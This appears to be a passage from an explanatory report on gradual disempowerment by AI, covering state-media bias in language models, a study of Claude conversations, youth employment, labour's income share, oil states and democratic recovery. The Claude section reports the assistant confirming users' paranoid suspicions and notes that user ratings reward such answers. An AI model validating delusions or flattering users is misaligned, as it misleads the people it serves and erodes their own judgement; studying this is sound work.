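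Poor AI coverage of a language can be dangerous. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. Machine translation into or from Tigrinya has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and, in information given to patients about their treatment, intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A family that needs reliable answers may have to ask in another language, and over time its children might have less reason to use their own.

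Adding a language to a chatbot can create a problem because governments may have written much of the text available in that language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media's share of web data was highest in Uyghur, at 17.8 percent.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, reported the 37-country result that tighter media control goes with answers more favourable to the government. They compared answers in each country's main language with answers in English. This is only a correlation, so Waight and colleagues also looked for a cause in China:

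- In a large public training dataset, 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.
- They gave an open model extra training on as few as 6,400 documents from state-coordinated media. When asked in Chinese, it then produced a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time.
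- Human judges compared commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions, without knowing the original language of each. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable than the English one in 75 percent of comparisons.

The training experiment is strong evidence that state media can influence a model, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media. Chatbots that search the web also direct people to state media. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) covers AI systems' citations in 16 countries. In the local language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. State-controlled outlets received 16.7 percent of citations to a country's own media when users asked in the local language, but 6.0 percent when they asked in English. Someone who reads only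 the local language may therefore get a more official version of events from the same chatbot.

### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

Variety can also fall if people stop judging for themselves. The largest study of this, *Who's in Charge?*, covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

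They considered a person disempowered if their beliefs became inaccurate, their value judgements stopped reflecting their own values, or their actions went against those values. Losing a skill didn't count by itself, so someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars would not be considered disempowered.

A person's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to these outcomes. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then graded the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the last column applies them to an assumed 100 million conversations a day.

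| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Rate of severe potential | At 100 million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | About 77,000 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | About 48,000 |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 17,000 |

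Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

In the severe cases of distorted reality, Claude often agreed with users' suspicions. Some users described ordinary events, such as a technical fault or a remark at work, as signs that someone was spying on them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". In other conversations, users asked Claude for the exact wording of messages to their partners and sent them almost unchanged. Users mostly sought this kind of help and seldom objected to it.

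### Potential is not harm

The 77,000 are conversations, not people whom AI has misled. Suppose a chatbot tells two users that their colleagues are plotting against them. One ignores it, and the other resigns. Both conversations have severe potential, but only the second has done harm. One person might also account for dozens of the conversations. The calculation also assumes that every chatbot behaves like Claude and has similar users.

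The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, or about 48,000 and 18,000 a day at the same scale. These figures include conversations with only moderate potential, so they aren't shares of those in the table. They may be too low, since people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot. But the study had no comparison group, so some of these users might have believed or done the same things without AI.

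Automated grading adds further uncertainty. In more than 95 percent of cases, the model's grade was within one level of a human's, but that figure includes any moderate cases the model graded as severe. Such errors can greatly change the estimated rate of something rare. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it could not follow a person whose judgement weakened over several months.

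In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its model simply to please users could therefore make the problem worse. The researchers tested one of the models Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged such behaviour.

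Moderate and severe potential became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. AI may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Reliance and critical thinking

In about 1 in 2,500 conversations, users showed severe dependence on Claude, meaning they seemed unable to get through the day without it. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence involved people whose other sources of support had collapsed. AI may have weakened these people's independence, or they may have turned to it because they had nobody else.

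The evidence on critical thinking has a similar problem. The United Nations panel, citing Gerlich (2025), says that AI can undermine critical thinking when it replaces mental effort, but doesn't say how large the effect is. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research by Kosmyna and colleagues that linked AI use to reduced brain activity, but this may only mean that AI made the task easier, as a calculator does. Abdulhai and colleagues also report that students who already struggled with writing were more likely to adopt AI text wholesale. If heavy users reason worse than light users, the difference could therefore predate their use of AI. A better study would randomly assign people to work with or without AI for several months, then test everyone's reasoning without it.

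### Could the loss become permanent?

Qiu and colleagues describe a loop that could make a loss of variety last. An AI system learns what its users believe and repeats it to them. The users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the system learns from them again. In their mathematical model, each user also receives accurate but imprecise evidence about the world. The group nevertheless fails to reach the truth if

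(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means giving another's view as much weight as one's own. With 100 users, trust slightly above 0.1 in both directions is enough.

The result depends on the assumptions that users don't realize the AI is repeating their own views and that they never talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI's independent sources of knowledge could counteract the loop. They also simulated the loop with 100 AI agents, whose opinions converged. But every agent ran on the same small model, so the agents may have agreed more easily than people would.

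Their evidence from real users is mixed. After some new versions of ChatGPT came out, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower, but in other cases it increased. A new version can also attract different users or encourage different tasks, so a lasting drop does not necessarily mean that anyone's beliefs have narrowed.

Some changes have already reversed, such as the rise in shared phrases in CHI papers. The United Nations panel says that existing evidence on AI's cultural and personal effects consists of snapshots, which cannot show how the effects build up. Languages are the clearest case where a loss could be permanent, because a language can disappear once parents stop passing it on. But many languages were declining long before chatbots, and better translation could help people keep using their own. Researchers could test whether AI speeds up the decline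 by tracking which language parents speak to their children as AI spreads through local schools and clinics.

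## Would people lose economic bargaining power, and political voice with it?

The economic part of the argument for gradual disempowerment depends on three claims: that AI will replace human labour across most of the economy, that workers' share of national income will then fall permanently, and that governments will give less attention to people whose work they no longer need. One can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The most detailed evidence is about jobs, although much of it predates the widespread use of AI agents.

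### Employment in exposed occupations

AI use at work is common but often occasional. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 percent of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

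The International AI Safety Report 2026 found no clear effect of AI on total employment so far, though it noted weaker demand for people starting their careers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. In June, Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs count of 136,000 layoffs attributed to AI over three years in the United States, which has about 160 million workers. That count excludes jobs that employers stopped filling, even though the clearest change has been in hiring.

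Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much a language model could speed up the work. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by 6 percent, and by 4 percent even in the most exposed group.

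Employers hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, but young people who already had such jobs left or lost them less often than before. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This difference is the study's best evidence that AI plays a part, because a general slump in office work wouldn't obviously produce it.

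Government records show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries and states fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

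### Other explanations for the decline

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, and other events may have contributed to it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, many companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and the pandemic had disrupted young people's education. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed their estimate, but adjusting for each occupation's share of college graduates shrank the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 to 9 percentage points. It is unclear which figure is better. AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

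The end of the pandemic boom explains some of the decline but probably not all of it. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by 30 points, the first 13 of which only reversed the boom. ADP's clients may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only 2 points, and not statistically significant, in the American Community Survey. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in the government records.

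The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not driving the weak job market, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. However, some of them work in exposed clerical and customer-service jobs. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which has data up to the first half of 2026, found that for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure, employment fell by about 8 percent among under-30s and by about 10 percent among those without a college degree. The fall among people without degrees also makes it less likely that worse college education explains the whole decline.

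Ordinary recessions can produce a similar pattern. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much employment young workers lost in exposed industries, compared with older workers and with other industries. By the end of 2025 the relative loss was about 16 percent. In the same industries, it was about 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–09 recession. The main difference is that older workers in these industries also lost jobs then, whereas this time their employment appears to have held steady or grown.

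A more direct test is to compare employers that use AI with those that don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, chatbot users' earnings and hours had changed no more than those of similar non-users, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

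The Danish result counts against the simple story that employers adopt AI and then stop hiring juniors. But Meng and Chen cite American research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger that found slower junior hiring inside firms that adopted AI. Comparisons between firms can also miss effects on a firm without AI, which might lose customers to one that has it, or leave a vacancy open because it expects better tools next year. The Danish records end in December 2024, and even *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* covers only two quarters of what it calls the "AI agent era".

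A fall in hiring can weaken workers' bargaining power even if nobody is dismissed, because an employee's threat to leave unless given a raise is less credible when other employers aren't recruiting. The economists Rodgers and Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy and, according to CIO Dive, link about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. Still, workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, infer only a slight effect on the overall unemployment rate. AI has not yet replaced labour broadly, but this is weak evidence about the effects of more capable agents.

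### When automation raises or lowers wages

Economists often study automation with a task-based model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). The model treats production as a long list of tasks, each of which either people or machines perform. In a simple version, every task receives an equal and fixed part of total spending, so workers' share of income equals the share of tasks they perform. The average wage is then

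wage = s × (Y ÷ L)

Here s is the share of tasks that people perform, Y is total output and L is the number of workers. Automation lowers s but raises output per worker, because firms automate to produce more cheaply. Wages fall if s shrinks by a larger factor than output per worker grows. The table gives invented figures for five cases.

| Case | Tasks people perform | Output per worker | Average wage |
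|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Automation with a small productivity gain | 45% | $120,000 | $54,000 |
| Automation with a large productivity gain | 45% | $150,000 | $67,500 |
| Small gain, but new tasks for people | 54% | $120,000 | $64,800 |
| Almost complete automation | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

A mediocre technology can therefore be worse for wages than an excellent one, because it replaces workers without adding much output. To keep wages at $60,000, output per worker would have to rise by a third in the second case and sixtyfold in the last. The simple version may be too pessimistic about human work that is hard to do without. If AI prepared legal cases in minutes but a human judge still had to hear each one, spending on judges could rise and push up workers' share.

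New tasks helped workers recover from earlier waves of automation, and AI is creating some as well. At Danish workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. This time, though, AI may learn to do the new tasks too.

Wages in a particular job also depend on which of its tasks AI takes over, according to work by Autor and Thompson that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. If AI does an accountant's routine data entry, the remaining work requires more expertise, so there may be fewer accountants earning more. If it does the difficult part, more people can do what remains, and pay may fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI, possibly because these effects cancelled out or because employers adjust salaries slowly. Their data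 leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed occupations.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, applies the same approach to AI that may eventually do everything people can do. In its scenarios, wages can keep rising if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. If machines can do every task, wages collapse, since few employers will pay a person $40 an hour for something a machine does for $2. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation displaces workers faster than companies add the equipment that makes workers productive, or if a fixed resource, such as land, limits growth. Some customers would still want a human nurse or footballer, but there would have to be enough of those jobs to keep wages up for everyone else looking for work.

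### Why workers' share of US income is so low

In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, the total income from producing goods and services in the country. The year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of that income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

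The task-based model predicts that labor's share of income will fall when machines take over work, but most of the fall happened too early for AI to explain it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a different measure of the share, which is higher partly because it counts some of the income of self-employed people as pay. That measure fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, as Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers*. It has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to a chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, so most of the 11-point decline came before ChatGPT existed.

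In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein explains changes in workers' share of income with a simple formula. The share's growth equals pay growth minus inflation and productivity growth. If pay rises by 4 percent, prices by 3 percent and productivity by 2 percent, the share shrinks by about 1 percent, for example from 50 to 49.5 percent of income. A war that raises energy prices can therefore lower the share without any automation, and Bernstein notes that war-related inflation has recently outpaced wages.

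Tax rules account for part of the longer decline. Many owners of medical practices, consultancies and similar firms have changed their firms' legal form so that income from their own work counts as profit, which lowers their taxes. Bernstein cites an estimate by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that such changes explain about a third of the decline. The money still goes to people who work, although they are often well paid.

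The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found that labor's share of income has moved since the pandemic much as it did after recessions before 2000, and that the fall took place within industries. These findings give little reason to think that something new is happening. However, AI that replaced staff at banks and shops would also lower the share within industries, so the second finding doesn't rule out AI as a cause. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, the economist Gregory Daco thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI, which is another reason to doubt its role.

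AI could also reduce workers' share of income without replacing any workers, if the investment boom brought chipmakers enormous profits. Those profits might disappear when the boom ended, whereas a fall caused by automation would probably last longer. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by checking whether the share falls most in the firms that automate most, and whether it keeps falling when employers are short of staff.

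Nobody can yet tell whether the fall is permanent. The share stayed near 63 percent for decades in the late twentieth century and has not returned there since, so a decline can last 25 years. But none of the explanations above would make a recovery impossible.

### Evidence from oil states

Even a permanent fall in workers' income would not necessarily cost them their political influence. The nearest historical test is oil, which lets a government pay its bills without relying much on its citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East and after he allowed for other differences between countries. Ross found at least limited support for three explanations:

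- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so citizens demand less accountability.
- They can spend more on police and soldiers.
- Growth based on oil does less to spread education and create varied, skilled jobs, which tend to help democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo thought comparisons between countries were misleading. A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries and so rely on oil, in which case bad government explains both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they therefore followed individual countries over long periods to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect, and in many of their tests greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

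In reply, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross found in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil industries. Before that, foreign companies kept much of the profit. This would explain why a study of two centuries finds less harm than a study of recent decades. It also suggests that the political danger depends on who controls the money.

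Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so a government would have to tax their profits, and the companies could threaten to move or withhold investment. This arrangement is closer to the oil industry before nationalization. The companies might gain more influence over the government without making it independent of its citizens. The comparison with later oil states fits better where a ruling party controls the companies or a government takes them over.

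The US government is also far from being able to fund itself from AI profits. Individual income and payroll taxes provided more than 80 percent of federal revenue in fiscal year 2024, and corporate income tax about a tenth. A large shift from the first share to the second would be an early sign that the government depended less on workers.

In another respect, the comparison with oil may understate the danger, because oil revenue can pay police officers and soldiers but cannot replace them, as AI eventually might. Oil states also show that losing political voice doesn't have to mean poverty. Qatar's citizens are among the richest in the world but have little say in who governs them.

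In a later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), Ross concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. The evidence that it destroys established democracies is much weaker. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. The analogy therefore gives more reason to worry about citizens who are already struggling to gain political influence than about those with strong parties, courts and elections. But it can't rule out a loss of influence in a democracy where hardly anyone works, because no such country has existed.

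### The faster danger of a financial crisis

AI could make the financial system less stable and cause severe economic damage much sooner than gradual disempowerment would. A financial crisis would be most likely if AI earned less than investors expected, whereas gradual disempowerment requires AI to succeed at replacing people.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that the financing of AI is growing very quickly and is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the AI company then fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer. The Bank says such links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

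The largest cloud-computing companies will issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion, and some of these commitments do not appear as debt in their accounts. For instance, a separate company might borrow to build a data centre while a cloud company promises to rent it or guarantees the loan. This makes it harder for lenders to judge how much the cloud company may eventually owe.

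The Bank describes how losses could spread. If investors lowered their forecasts of AI revenue, share prices would fall, and funds that had borrowed to invest might have to sell other assets to repay their lenders. If they sold government bonds, governments would have to pay more to borrow, just as they needed money to support the economy. Public debt is already high in many countries, which leaves governments less able to respond.

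This has not happened so far, and the Bank considers the UK financial system resilient. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week of November 2026, but their share prices partly recovered and the effects on other markets were limited. The loss was 40 times the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues set as the financial threshold for a catastrophe, although a temporary fall in share prices does much less harm than the same loss of homes, factories or wages.

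A crash could weaken workers' position while leaving open whether AI will eventually replace them. The New York Fed notes that workers' share of income dropped sharply during the global financial crisis and did not meaningfully rebound later in the expansion. Young people in the occupations now most exposed to AI also lost out after 2008, and could do so again if an AI boom failed.

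## Would societies correct course, or would the damage be permanent?

People who disagree about AI's social harms often disagree most about whether societies could undo them. If a country of 10 million people loses free elections for five years, that amounts to 50 million person-years without a real vote. If it never regains them, the total reaches 5 billion after 500 years, even without population growth. Someone who expects societies to recover can therefore accept a grim forecast for the next decade without considering the risk existential.

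Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on societies adapting, while Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and the theory of gradual disempowerment depend on them failing to adapt. The prediction that an AI-backed autocracy would last because its rulers would no longer need human soldiers or heirs also depends on that failure.

### Costly, hard or impossible to reverse

A change is costly to reverse if people could undo it, but only at great expense. Jedlička's example is Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. Engineers could still rebuild the whole network to another width, but hardly anyone would think it worth the money.

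A change is hard to reverse if people might fail even when they are willing to make sacrifices. For instance, a new government may have no legal way to dismiss judges who are loyal to its predecessor and block its reforms. A change is impossible to reverse if no effort could restore what was lost, as when a language dies out unrecorded.

A risk is existential only if the damage is impossible to reverse, or so hard to reverse that nobody ever does. Much of the evidence about AI concerns changes that could be reversed with effort. An office that has rebuilt its procedures around an AI agent could go back to human work by hiring and training people. But delay can make such a change harder to undo. The office could call its former staff in the first year, but 20 years later most of them would have retired and it would have to reconstruct their methods from old documents.

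### A model with a point of no return

A small model shows why some damage might last after its cause has gone. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let x be the health of a society's institutions, from 0 (collapsed) to 1 (fully healthy), and let p be a steady pressure on them, such as a constant flow of disinformation. Health changes over time according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.3) − p

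The first part of the right-hand side describes how institutions repair or weaken themselves. It is positive above 0.3, because courts, newspapers and voters can still fix one another's failures, and negative below 0.3, because the remaining institutions are too weak to defend themselves. The table shows how different amounts of pressure affect a society that starts in full health.

| Pressure (p) | Level at which health settles | Tipping point | Largest sudden loss it can survive |
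|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.09 | Collapses to 0 | None | None |

A pressure of 0.08 lowers the society's health by only a fifth, but reduces the largest shock it can survive by nearly four fifths. This is the kind of hidden fragility Kasirzadeh has in mind. Above about 0.085, the pressure damages institutions faster than they can repair themselves, and they collapse without any shock. The collapse can look like stability for a long time. At a pressure of 0.09, health falls about 17 times as fast at 0.3 as at 0.73.

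Removing the pressure may not be enough if it happens too late. If people remove it when the institutions' health is at 0.4, the institutions recover by themselves. If they wait until health is at 0.2, the decline continues unless something else, such as a mass movement or foreign support, lifts health above 0.3.

None of this would happen in a society without a threshold. Suppose instead that

dx/dt = 0.1(1 − x) − p

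A pressure of 0.09 would then push health down to 0.1, but health would return to 1 whenever the pressure ended, so the damage would be terrible but not permanent. Two people could agree on every measurement of AI's present harms and still disagree about whether severe damage would be permanent, because both equations predict recovery from mild damage. Only evidence from societies that have suffered severe damage can show which equation is closer to the truth.

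### Jedlička's objection

In both equations, the pressure stays fixed whatever people do about it. Jedlička thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues make a similar mistake, because the feedback in their scenarios only makes harms worse. In his view, a society that was losing its jobs or its political influence would notice, argue about it and fight back.

People respond to what they believe is happening, even if they are wrong. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička applies this to layoffs, where the public's view of who is to blame may matter more than whether AI caused the layoffs. A company that blamed AI for job cuts it would have made anyway could still provoke a campaign against AI.

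Beliefs can lead to organized action. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička expects stronger resistance to AI, partly because many of the threatened workers are highly skilled professionals who may be better at organizing. He also expects conflict between people whose income depends on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it.

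Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

He calls the most dramatic possibility a "social singularity". A "technological singularity" is a point at which AI progress becomes explosive. In a social singularity, people expect that point and react so strongly that they redirect AI development before it arrives. If people predicted disempowerment, their reaction could then prevent it.

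Jedlička's criticism is fair but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's path towards collapse includes partial recoveries, and Jedlička acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt, though they assume AI-enhanced security forces would contain it. His historical examples show that people resist new technology, but not that they succeed. He says himself that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently.

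Uneven adoption of AI makes a worldwide loss of influence less likely, but it offers little to people in a country where the loss has already happened. Good worker protections would not necessarily produce resistance either. Jedlička thinks Europe's welfare states may prevent social tension by cushioning the loss of jobs. If so, their citizens would have less reason to revolt and might give up their influence more peacefully than people elsewhere.

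### Resistance needs influence

Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, could reply that resistance depends on the influence people are losing. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, partly because the studios still needed scripts from human writers. A strike costs an employer nothing if machines already do the strikers' work. Protesters would face a similar problem with automated police.

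In the model, AI could both increase the pressure on institutions and slow their repair. As the harm grew, people would have more reason to resist but less power to do so. The outcome would depend on whether the harm became obvious while they could still act.

A sudden loss of 5 million jobs would probably provoke an effective response, because the people who lost them would be angry and would still have votes, savings and former colleagues with jobs. A gradual hiring freeze gives people less to rally around. So far, American payroll data look more like a gradual freeze.

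The reply is weaker for influence that doesn't depend on work. A retired person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and a court can rule against a company whether or not the company needs the judge. Jedlička's objection therefore holds best in countries where elections and courts still function. It holds much less well for people whose only real power was that somebody needed their labour.

### How often democracies recover

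The best record of societies reversing severe political damage comes from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that scores how democratic countries are. Its researchers use "autocratization" for a substantial move away from democracy and "U-turn" for a decline that leads directly to a recovery.

V-Dem's *U-turns*, a policy brief from January 2025, counts 99 declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in about 80 percent of the 99 cases. But in 46 percent of all cases, the decline reversed after a breakdown, on average within about five years of when it began. The recovering countries relied mainly on independent courts, honest elections, broad opposition alliances and mass protest.

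Reversing a decline quickly seems to matter a great deal. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had returned to its previous level after a decline that lasted more than a decade. V-Dem concludes that after that long, reversal becomes "close to impossible". This resembles the model's point of no return, but it could also be that strong rulers both stay in power longer and are harder to remove, rather than becoming entrenched over time.

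The figures also leave out slower recoveries. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts a recovery only if it closely follows the decline and is partly a reaction to it. It excludes Ghana's move towards democracy in 1992, for example, because Jerry Rawlings had by then ruled for a decade after his coup and reshaped the country's institutions. A country that doesn't make a U-turn can therefore still become a democracy later.

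Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, are much less optimistic about U-turns. They point out that 36 of the 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022 began and ended in countries that were not democracies. Of the countries that returned to democracy before 1994, more than 80 percent kept their restored level for at least five years. Of those that returned since then, nearly 90 percent did not. The only exceptions were Malawi and Mali, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

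Damage can outlast the government that caused it because a defeated government leaves its laws and loyalists behind. After Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, the Constitutional Tribunal, which the party had filled with its supporters, obstructed the new government's efforts to free the media from political control. New leaders also like having the powers they inherit. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, promised democratic reform after his predecessor had him imprisoned, but his government later restricted the opposition and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. A reformer who inherited a national system of AI surveillance might also decide to keep it.

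This instability counts against both resilience and permanence, since neither the recoveries nor the authoritarian periods before them lasted. Many of these countries seem to move back and forth between the two, which is bad for the people who live there but very different from lock-in.

Hungary is now a test of whether a society can correct course after democratic decline. Among countries with ongoing declines that did not follow a recent democratic opening, Hungary's was the largest, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). Its democracy score fell by 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 2009, and V-Dem had classed it as an autocracy since 2018. On 12 April 2026, voters ended Viktor Orbán's 16-year rule. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) reports that, with almost all votes counted, Péter Magyar's party had 53 percent of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats, enough to change the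 constitution.

Hungary's election shows that voters can remove a government after far more than ten years of democratic decline, but not yet that a country can regain its earlier level of democracy after so long. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) describes Magyar's mandate as strong but not limitless. If Hungary's courts and media recover by the early 2030s, V-Dem's ten-year limit will be much more doubtful.

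Hungary is also an exception to a wider trend. In 2025, 44 countries with 41 percent of the world's people were becoming less democratic, while 18 countries with 5 percent were becoming more democratic. V-Dem adds that some declines, including those in Russia and Türkiye, ended because the countries had become stable autocracies.

These records give good reason to expect that many societies would recover from early political damage by AI. They are weaker evidence about the later stages, because the recoveries depended on voters, judges and protesters whom AI might have weakened by then. V-Dem also notes that autocrats occasionally lose power through their own mistakes, such as calling a referendum they wrongly expect to win. AI that gave rulers a more accurate picture of public opinion would make such mistakes rarer, though officials would still have reasons to give it false figures.

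### Stagnant wages in industrial Britain

Early industrial Britain is the usual example of an economy that corrected itself slowly. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares what British workers produced with what they could buy with their wages:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

By Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half in the middle of the nineteenth, then returned almost to its old level around 1900. The decline alone lasted longer than most working lives.

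Allen's explanation is mainly economic. New machines raised profits, and their owners invested those profits in more machines and buildings. Once they had built up enough of both, wages rose in line with what each worker produced. The machine-breakers had lost long before then, so this case is weak evidence that resistance corrects a technology's course.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) doubts that there was much to correct. Using newer estimates of output and prices, he finds that labour's share of income rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, but at the expense of landowners. Wages grew slowly mainly because the whole economy did. By 1820, after 50 years of famous inventions, output per worker had risen by only 16 percent and workers' purchasing power by 12 percent.

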